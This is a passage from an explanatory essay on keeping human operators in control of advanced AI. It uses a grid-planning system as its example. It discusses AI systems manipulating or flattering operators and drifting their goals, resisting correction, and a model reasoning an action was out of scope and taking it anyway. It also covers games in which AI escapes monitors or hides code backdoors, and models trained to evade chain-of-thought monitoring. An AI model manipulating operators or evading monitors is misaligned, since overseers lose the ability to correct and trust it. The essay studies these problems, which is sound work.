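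Some flaws could also prevent their own correction. For example, a planner might accept every correction except those that seemed to endanger a hospital. The exception looks harmless and might not matter for years, but the planner would then resist the correction that would remove it. A faulty update could also break whatever made the planner accept updates. Other critics argue that a system can become less corrigible in so many ways that its corrigibility is unlikely to withstand them all. A reasonable reply is that these ways aren't independent, since training probably changes a system along relatively few of them. But no one can reliably measure corrigibility, particularly the motives behind apparently cooperative behavior, so it is hard to tell which side is right.

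The claim is plausible for visible flaws in a system that its developers understand well. It is much less well supported for flaws that affect how the system reports on itself. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting known obstacles. This shows that a round of revision can make an important flaw worse, but it doesn't refute the claim, because nobody knows how corrigible those models were to begin with.

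In a direct test, researchers would give many copies of a model different kinds and amounts of incorrigibility. Each copy would then help revise itself or train its successor over several generations, while developers who didn't know its flaws tried to correct it. If the copies became steadily more corrigible from a wide range of starting points, that would be good evidence for a broad basin of attraction around corrigibility. If only the nearly perfect copies improved, the basin would be narrow. If hidden flaws survived while visible ones disappeared, the process would mainly be selecting for concealment.

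The experimenters would need to repeat the test with stronger models and measure corrigibility in situations where accepting a correction meant failing at the task. They would also need a comparison group that went through the same revisions without the models' help. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the models' own corrigibility had caused the improvement or the developers were just good at fixing models.

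## Systems that change what the operator wants

A planner that accepts every correction still depends on the dispatcher to want the right things, and years of working with the planner can change what the dispatcher wants. The planner can then match the dispatcher's stated goals perfectly because it helped form them.

Suppose a dispatcher starts the job wanting to protect the people who would suffer most in a power cut. The planner's display gives each plan one figure, the customer-minutes lost, calculated by multiplying the number of customers cut off by the length of the cut in minutes. One plan would cut off 400 empty holiday flats for two hours, losing 48,000 customer-minutes. Another would cut off 30 homes for three hours, losing 5,400, but patients in those homes depend on electric breathing equipment. In the first month, the dispatcher ignores the figure and cuts off the flats. After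 a year of watching the figure turn green or red, the dispatcher cuts off the homes without hesitating, and writes "minimise customer-minutes lost" when the company asks for updated rules.

The checks for misstatement and drift would miss this, because a fresh copy of the planner would make the same choice and the new rule exactly matches what the dispatcher now wants. By the goal-based definition, the dispatcher seems to be in control, because he or she set a goal and the hybrid system reliably achieves it. But the dispatcher came to care less about the patients because they never appeared on the screen, not because he or she learned anything about them that would justify it.

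### Informing, persuading, manipulating and flattering

An operator's goals can change for good reasons. A dispatcher who learns how quickly the batteries in breathing equipment run down, for example, should probably change priorities. Whether a system's influence on those goals is acceptable depends largely on how the influence works.

Suppose a planner's top-ranked plan is to cut power to an industrial estate. The planner *informs* the dispatcher if it reports what is needed to compare the plans, including the facts against its own choice. It *persuades* if it argues openly for the plan and the dispatcher can examine and reject the arguments. It *manipulates* if it gains agreement by bypassing the dispatcher's judgement, for example by hiding an alternative or inventing a deadline. It *flatters* if it endorses the dispatcher's view because the dispatcher holds it, which researchers call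 sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026), which measures sycophancy in language models, counts a response as sycophantic if it uncritically agrees with the user's belief or framing instead of giving an independent or balanced assessment.

True advice chosen for its effect is harder to classify. Suppose the planner has learned that this dispatcher, a former nurse, nearly always approves plans that mention a hospital. It reports that its plan spares the hospital but leaves out that every other plan does too. One test is whether the advice would still influence the dispatcher if they knew why the planner chose it. Here the dispatcher would stop treating the hospital as a reason to approve the plan, so the advice is manipulation. If only that plan spared the hospital, the dispatcher would still want to know, and the same sentence would be fair persuasion. A flashing red alarm also passes the test, because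 dispatchers know it works partly by startling them and want it to.

Flattery needs a different test, because a planner that agrees with a dispatcher who is right is just being accurate. The planner is flattering the dispatcher if it would have endorsed the opposite proposal just as strongly.

The customer-minutes display doesn't fit any of the four descriptions well. Its figures are accurate, and nobody chose them to change the dispatcher's priorities, so a rule against manipulation would not address this problem.

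### The argument that aligned systems deplete agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that such changes are the normal result of building AI that does what people intend. By agency they mean a person's future ability to choose among several worthwhile goals and achieve them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's intentions depend on their surroundings, which increasingly include AI systems.
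2. People can't reliably tell when something else has shaped their intentions. They feel in control when events match their expectations, and this feeling can persist after they have lost real control.
3. An intent-aligned system looks for actions that people will approve of. Nothing in its objective protects the range of goals open to them later.
4. Simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy than varied ones, so a powerful system will tend to move people towards them.
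5. Intent-aligned systems will therefore reduce human agency, even if they are truthful and don't seek power.

They illustrate this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. In one version, random events raise or lower the value the person puts on each action. Over 10,000 steps, the person keeps choosing all four about equally often. In another version, an AI recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that action's value. Each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but the person ends up choosing only one action.

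A small, steady nudge can have a substantial effect over many choices because random influences mostly cancel out. If chance moves a value up or down by 1 at each step, the typical net change after 10,000 steps is about 100. A nudge of 0.005 per step in a constant direction adds 50 over those steps. A dispatcher who made 20 choices per shift would reach 10,000 in 500 shifts, or between two and three years.

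The simulation supports the claim that a small, consistent influence can have a large effect, but not the fourth step, because Mitelut and colleagues built the nudge into the simulation instead of showing that a system would learn to use it. The simulation also leaves out influences that could counteract the nudge, such as a real dispatcher's colleagues, training, and complaints from hospital managers.

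One could also object that people intend to keep their agency, so a properly aligned system would protect it. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this and reply that preserving agency has to be a separate, primary objective. Their reply is convincing for changes that people don't notice, because a system that learns from approval receives no complaints about them, but it is weaker for changes that people can see and reject.

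Having fewer options also doesn't always mean having less agency. A dispatcher who gives up a dangerous switching shortcut has lost nothing worth keeping. Mitelut and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only goals that promote well-being. In simplified form, they want a system to choose the action a that maximises

expected approval of a + K(a),

where K adds up the value of the goals that people could still pursue afterwards and penalises any loss. The penalty can be so large that no economic gain would make up for it. Someone then has to decide which goals promote well-being, and Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to make these evaluations. An operator worried about the planner's influence on his or her goals would have to trust the planner to judge which goals are worth preserving.

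### When preferences can be influenced

A better case for the fourth step comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI developers usually model a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, which scores each outcome. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. A system that adds up people's ratings as they give them is maximising

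U = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1),

where s_t is the situation at time t, a_t is the system's action and θ_t is the person's state of mind at that moment.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one +100. Over ten steps, converting him gives a total of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, and this is the best policy whenever there are more than two steps. The system can do this without valuing conspiracy theories or intending to manipulate Bob, as long as it is able to change him and has enough time to benefit.

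Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person would give higher average ratings after the change than the system could ever earn without it, then influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period. This adds a condition to Mitelut and colleagues' fourth step. A planner that learns from dispatchers' ratings over several years has an incentive to make the dispatchers easier to please only if it can find a way to do so and the gain outweighs the loss.

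Making the system plan only for the short term would rule out slow influence, but it wouldn't solve the problem. It could encourage influence that gets immediate results, such as clickbait, which reduces trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could pursue when a person's preferences change, including satisfying their initial, current or final preferences. Each objective either encourages questionable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The most cautious one requires the system's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing, according to every reward function the person might come to have. Under this rule, a planner could add a newly opened clinic to the protected list, because the dispatcher would approve both before and after their preferences changed. It couldn't drop the patients with breathing equipment,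 because the dispatcher would have objected a year ago.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

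The AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points. Elite debaters moved them 4.6 points less than the AI did, and professional canvassers moved them 5.9 points less. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

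The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered less, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05).

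The participants were online survey-takers discussing public policy, whereas dispatchers are professionals who know their subject. Knowledge seems to help people resist persuasion a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But this compares two kinds of persuader, so it doesn't show how far an AI could move an expert. Dispatchers also see the results of many of their decisions, which makes it harder to persuade them of something false about a line's capacity, but they get no such feedback on whether a hospital matters more than a water works.

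The experimenters had also instructed their AI to persuade, which a grid company would presumably not do. But a control room is a more favourable setting for influence in another way, because a dispatcher uses the planner on every shift. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a conversational planner could shift a dispatcher's view of priorities, but they don't show by how much.

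### Influence in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out what happens when nobody has told the AI to persuade. It defines people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For value judgements, it counts the potential as severe if a user systematically leaves moral decisions to the AI. An AI model rated the conversations, and in a validation test over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

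Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. A dispatcher's work has elements of both, since it combines technical tasks such as calculating power flows with nontechnical decisions such as who loses power.

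Users who gave the AI moral decisions to make had nearly always asked for its verdict, and they rarely challenged it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that some people had acted on distorted beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or taken actions they regretted (0.018%). They detected no case of someone adopting value judgements that weren't their own. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because their method relied on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation, which the dispatcher who adopted the customer-minutes figure would never have done.

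In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train a system on such ratings may reward the influence they want to avoid, much as in Bob's case. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score responses in training, its scores did not strongly favor or penalize disempowering answers.

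Sycophancy is more common. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites findings that AI models affirmed users' actions 49–51% more often than people did, and that on SycEval, a test of factual agreement, they abandoned their first answer for the user's 58.2% of the time. But models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Scores also depend heavily on the test. Among the models included in both SycEval and ELEPHANT, a test of excessive validation of users' self-image, Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. A grid company would therefore need a test based on its own dispatchers' requests.

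Flattery is unlikely to give an operator new goals, but it can entrench existing ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes research in which people who talked to an agreeable AI became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, yet rated its answers as better. Greater capability may not help. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early work in which larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones.

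A dispatcher can reduce sycophancy by asking "Which district should lose power?" before giving an opinion. *SWAY* (2026) reports that models are much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions. Training sycophancy away is riskier, because *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that it is one case of a general process by which models revise their answers in response to new information, and suppressing it could make them less responsive to everything they are told. A planner that never changed its answer when the dispatcher disagreed might also disregard a report that a repair crew is on the line.

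### Protecting the operator's goals

Before installing the planner, the company could record dispatchers' priorities by asking them to rank twenty hard cases without any software, including the choice between the flats and the patients. It could repeat the exercise every year with the planner switched off. Priorities also change for other reasons, such as a new law or a bad winter, so the company should compare dispatchers who use the planner with others who don't yet. This comparison fits Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence as a difference from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system.

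The record works better as a warning than as a permanent instruction. A planner that always served the operator's original goals would resist good changes along with bad ones, and could harm the operator. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Keeping the goals fixed also doesn't reliably prevent influence. When Mitelut and colleagues gave their simulated AI only the person's initial values, the person's choices still narrowed, though less than before.

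**A separate procedure for changing goals.** The company could let dispatchers approve plans in seconds but require, for example, a written reason, a day's delay and the agreement of a colleague who doesn't use the planner before they change a priority permanently. The planner could supply facts but not propose the wording of the new priority. During a storm, dispatchers could still change a priority immediately, but the change would lapse at the end of the shift.

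This would have let someone ask why the patients had disappeared from the rules. It wouldn't have stopped the dispatcher from gradually caring less about them, and a colleague who had spent years with the same display might have agreed with the dispatcher. A day's delay may also be too short for persuasion to wear off, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured its decline only after several months. The procedure works best for deliberate changes. For gradual ones, the company also needs the yearly comparison and a display that includes what the dispatchers said they cared about.

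**Reviewing values together.** Under a proposal called reflective hybrid intelligence, the operator and the machine would both examine which values their decisions serve. The machine would combine formal reasoning and machine learning with ideas from psychology and philosophy, and point out moral considerations the operator may have overlooked. For example, after each month's storms, the planner could list every decision that conflicted with the dispatcher's original rankings, and the dispatcher would decide whether the decisions or the rankings were mistaken.

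Of the three remedies, this one is best suited to finding a gradual change, because few people would remember how they ranked the patients a year ago. But it also gives the planner a new way to steer the dispatcher's values, by choosing which oversights to mention. A sycophantic planner might find nothing wrong. The review would be safer if the dispatcher wrote down a judgement of each case first, and the planner presented cases and competing considerations without a verdict. A colleague could also pick some of the cases at random. The proposal is a framework and a research plan, so it is not yet known whether such reviews would improve anyone's judgement.

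### Learning from a better reasoner

One objection to all these precautions is that people should be free to learn from a machine that reasons better than they do. A planning system might flag that a dispatcher always cuts power to the same poor district, and present an argument that this is unfair. If the dispatcher changed priorities as a result, their goals would be better than before, and a procedure that treated the change as contamination would protect a prejudice. People seek out teachers and therapists partly to change. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't count deference as disempowering in itself.

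Mathematics alone can't distinguish such cases from Bob's. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in his example may seem desirable if one changes the story but keeps all the numbers. Few people would object, for instance, if the system introduced Bob to difficult music that he disliked at first and later loved.

The objection is right that operators' goals should be able to change, but it depends on operators being able to recognise a better argument. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and a planner that reasons well can produce a good case for almost any priority. Dispatchers can learn from the planner more safely if they can check its facts elsewhere, hear the best case against the change from someone else, and later explain the new priority without its help. The dispatcher convinced about the poor district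 could probably do all three, but the one who adopted the customer-minutes figure would struggle to explain why the patients no longer mattered.

A dispatcher's freedom to learn also differs from a private citizen's, because other people bear the consequences. Dispatchers are free to believe whatever the planner convinces them of, but patients with breathing equipment have a right to be heard before that belief becomes a rule.

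## Checking a system that reasons better than its operator

A dispatcher can sometimes check a plan that they could never have found. Suppose a district has thirty breakers, each open or closed, which gives more than a billion possible settings. If a simulator takes one second to test a setting, testing all of them would take 34 years, but testing the one the planner recommends takes a second. Similarly, a competent reader may need only a few days to confirm a mathematical proof that took years to find.

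This advantage depends on having a clear test. The simulator can confirm that a plan keeps every line within its limit, but confirming that no better plan exists requires searching for one. A dispatcher can therefore easily check that cutting off the industrial estate would work, but checking that it is necessary is harder.

Longer plans are also harder to check. If a dispatcher judges each of a plan's fifty steps separately and is right 99% of the time, the chance of judging all fifty correctly is about 60%. Some plans, such as the one to postpone maintenance on forty substations, produce results too late to help the dispatcher check them. And when a plan involves a trade-off, a simulator can calculate how long the hospital and the water works would each be without power, but it can't determine which matters more.

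### Using machines to help with checking

Scalable oversight means using machines to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dependency trap" that these methods have to deal with. People most want AI's help where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable.

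In the simplest method, critique, an AI model points out possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person decides whether they are real. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. The hope is that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. For example, if one model falsely claims that a switching plan is safe, the other can name the line the plan would overload, and the dispatcher needs to check only that line. People can also use a trusted weaker model to monitor a stronger, untrusted one.

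To test such methods, researchers need to know the right answers. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a common solution called sandwiching, which uses a model that is better than the unaided judges but worse than experts, who can therefore score the results.

The results for critique are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' output, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

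### Experiments with human judges

Debate has done better in two recent experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims about the disease. They answered before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds. The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

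In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low starting score in the debate condition.

| Experiment | Help from AI | Right before | Right after |
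|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

When Rahman and colleagues' judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, only 49% were still right at the end. In a debate, an opponent can point out the flaws in a bad argument to the judge.

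These gains are encouraging but limited, since guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time and 57.6% is not far above that. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers after the debate, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question added nothing. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they accounted for only 28% of the judgements, so a dispatcher who acted only when confident would often need another way to decide.

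Beating an adviser that is wrong half the time is also an easy test for debate, because a real planner is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case with 192 people and an older GPT model. Each person answered four difficult questions, on law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but the model was right 75% of the time by itself. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when the model was wrong, but didn't clearly improve their accuracy overall.

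AI help can make people worse at the part of the job where they are most needed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of items, and an AI model was right on 65.3%. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right on 78%.

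Shi and colleagues then had an AI model give people three possible answers with reasons. On the items that the model got wrong by itself, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy was 89.7% without help and 81.2% with it. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the gap. But the pattern is worrying for a grid company, since the main job of a dispatcher who checks plans is to catch the planner's mistakes.

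Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that people can improve the fact-checking of an AI model that is more accurate than they are. The model judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Using the human vote for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the model's search results and evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised it to 91.3%. People relied on the model too much when they also saw its explanation, confidence and verdict.

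This approach works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help, and on average the combinations did slightly worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The benefit may also be temporary, because Jain and colleagues found that even showing people only the evidence stopped helping as they gained practice.

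Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would save time, but Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The facts were probably in many models' training data, so debate may have had little to add. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

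### How checking changes with capability

For an operator whose planner keeps improving, it matters whether a checker that works today will still work against a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. They describe skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

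P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

Each model also has a general rating, for which Engels and colleagues use its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models. They propose that skill at a particular game depends on general capability in three stages:

- Below a minimum, g₁, the model can't play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference.
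- Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises in a straight line.
- Above g₂, skill stops rising, as when two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

A very weak checker might be unable to read a switching plan, while every checker above some level might catch all the errors the simulator can reveal. The slope between these two plateaus can differ for Guards and Houdinis. If it is steeper for Houdinis, general progress in AI will make oversight harder even if the checker improves as quickly as the planner.

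Engels and colleagues measured these relationships in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion. In Debate, a judge tries to choose the correct side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it and a third model narrates.

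The effect of capability varied a lot. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers.

### A chain of checkers

If a new planner is too far ahead of the dispatcher's trusted checker, the company could try to work up to it in stages. The checker would check a slightly stronger model, which would then become trusted and check a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so they multiply the stages' probabilities of success.

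When the final system is 400 general Elo points above the first checker, the estimated chance of success with the best number of stages for each game is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These rates fall further for stronger systems. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

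These figures are rough estimates. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, so estimating for a 400-point gap means extending the fitted lines beyond any pair that played. The researchers also told models to behave deceptively, and a system with its own reasons to deceive may act differently. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the stages are independent, but a model wrongly trusted at the first stage might help the next model pass.

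A simplified example explains why extra stages may not help. Suppose that skill rises one point for each point of general capability on both sides, and that the task gives the checker a fixed advantage of A points. With a 400-point gap and n equal stages,

success = [1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400))]^n.

| Checker's advantage | One stage of 400 | Two stages of 200 | Four stages of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
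| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |

Without an advantage, the checker has a 24% chance of passing each of two stages and a 6% chance of passing both. With a 400-point advantage, those chances rise to 76% and 58%. Nesting therefore helps only when the task favours the checker by enough. In this example, two stages are better than one only if the advantage is more than about 174 points.

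This agrees with Engels and colleagues' conditions. For the case where both slopes equal one, they prove that a single stage is best if the task favours neither side, and their calculations suggest the same if the task favours the system. As the checker's advantage becomes very large, the best number of stages approaches the gap times the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 400. For a 400-point gap this is about 2.3, so adding many more stages would do harm.

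The best number of stages depends on whether added capability helps the checkers more than the systems they check. If it does, the checker's advantage grows at each stage. This was the case in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where more stages were best for larger capability gaps. In Backdoor Code, added capability helped the attackers more, and two stages were best only for a middle range of gaps.

A grid simulator probably gives the checker a large advantage in judging whether a plan overloads a line. There is much less reason to rely on a chain of checkers to judge whether a maintenance policy will cause failures in ten years, because no stage has a reliable test. Even the favourable example fails 42% of the time, which is far too often for a company that needs to keep hospitals supplied with power.

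### The system's written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike the explanation a planner shows the dispatcher afterwards, the chain of thought is part of how the model arrives at the answer. It can reveal things that a simulator can't, such as a planner's decision to ignore a rule it had considered. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for instance, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway.

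Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. One test is to add something that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a manager prefers plan B. If the planner switches to plan B but its reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the choice. Even faithful reasoning may not predict well what a system will do. In the trading simulation, one model identified two holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them.

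Reasoning that reveals a problem is stronger evidence than reasoning that looks clean. Suppose 1% of a planner's plans break a rule, and its reasoning reveals 80% of these and never raises a false alarm. A plan whose reasoning looks clean then has a 0.2% chance of breaking a rule. If the reasoning reveals only 30% of the rule-breaking plans, that chance is 0.7%. The clean reasoning would look the same to the dispatcher in both cases.

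Gizmodo recalls a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect misconduct from its reasoning. Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease".

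These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra sometimes succeeded, but the findings don't show that it evades monitors in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But if that assessment depends partly on the model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning is harder to read may appear better behaved than it is. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

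The trend could continue for commercial reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read their models' reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. The experts' fear is a forecast about competitors, but a grid company choosing between two planners could reasonably count readable reasoning in a planner's favour.

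### Is an operator who depends on machine checkers still in control?

There is a good case that an operator can be in control while relying on a checker that reasons better than they do. Dispatchers already depend on meters they can't build and simulators whose equations they may not be able to solve. If control means being able to set and change goals and reliably achieve them, a dependable checker increases it. The dispatcher needs only good grounds for trusting the checker and a way to respond when it fails.

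The dispatcher can gather some of those grounds by testing the checker on plans with known flaws. If the checker catches all fifty planted flaws, that is good evidence that it misses fewer than about 6% of flaws of that kind. People can run this test without being able to find the flaws themselves, as long as whoever planted them keeps a record.

However, the dispatcher may only have replaced the problem of judging the planner with that of judging the checker. Planted flaws are limited to those somebody knew how to make, and a stronger planner may make mistakes that nobody thought to plant. If the dispatcher can't tell which is right when the planner and checker disagree, the checker has real authority over the decision, as if the eight-year-old heir in Cotra's analogy had hired a second adult to assess the first.

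Agreement between the planner and the checker can also be misleading. Suppose 1% of plans are bad and the checker misses a tenth of them, so 0.1% of all plans are bad and get through. If half of the bad plans come from a flaw that the two machines share, and the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, the figure rises to 0.55%. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. A human check can therefore be useful even if the person is less accurate than a second machine, as long as the person judges the plan before seeing the machine's answer.

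How far an operator can rely on a machine checker depends on what it is checking. When a checker flags an overloaded line, a dispatcher can confirm the overload in the simulator, and so can rely on the checker much as on a meter. The dispatcher has no such test when two models agree that a ten-year maintenance policy is sound. If the models disagree about whether the hospital or the water works should keep its power, a more capable checker may supply better facts, but its capability doesn't give it the right to decide.

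## Designs that keep the operator deciding

If dispatchers can't reliably check a planner that reasons better than they do, the grid company can restrict the planner to giving advice, or redesign the dispatchers' job so they can still judge its advice. Both approaches have to withstand commercial pressure to let the planner act by itself.

### Tools that only give advice

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that very capable AI could be a "tool" instead of an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces his argument, compares two programs that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely results and the other actions that scored well. His example was Google Maps, which scores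 possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driver free to change the settings or ignore the answer. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything.

The dispatcher's second system, which recommends a switching plan and waits for an order, is a tool in this sense. Its safety depends heavily on what it displays. One commenter on the post imagined a tool with the goal of "peace on earth" that reports only "press Enter for achieving peace"; somebody presses it, and two years later only crickets are left. A real tool would show more, but it can't show every consequence of a plan, so its developers must decide how to select what the dispatcher sees. Critics pointed out that if developers score explanations by how users respond, the program is still maximising something, namely that score, and a misleading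 explanation may score best. Karnofsky's argument works only if choosing the plan and choosing how to present it remain separate steps, but in a language model trained on users' ratings, the same network does both.

Advice also changes the world when people follow it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that route planners can make driving in an area worse, because many drivers follow directions that suit each of them individually. If a dispatcher approves every plan, the company's tool is in practice an agent that acts after a short delay.

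### Cyborgism

"Cyborgism" (2023), a proposal for speeding up research on AI safety without building agents, gives the person more to do. It uses raw GPT models, which developers haven't yet trained to behave as assistants. A raw model continues any text in a plausible direction but doesn't hold to a goal from one page to the next, so the person supplies the goals. With a program called Loom, the person generates many continuations of the same text, keeps a promising one and continues from there. The proposal calls the person and model together a cyborg if human preferences alone coordinate the thinking.

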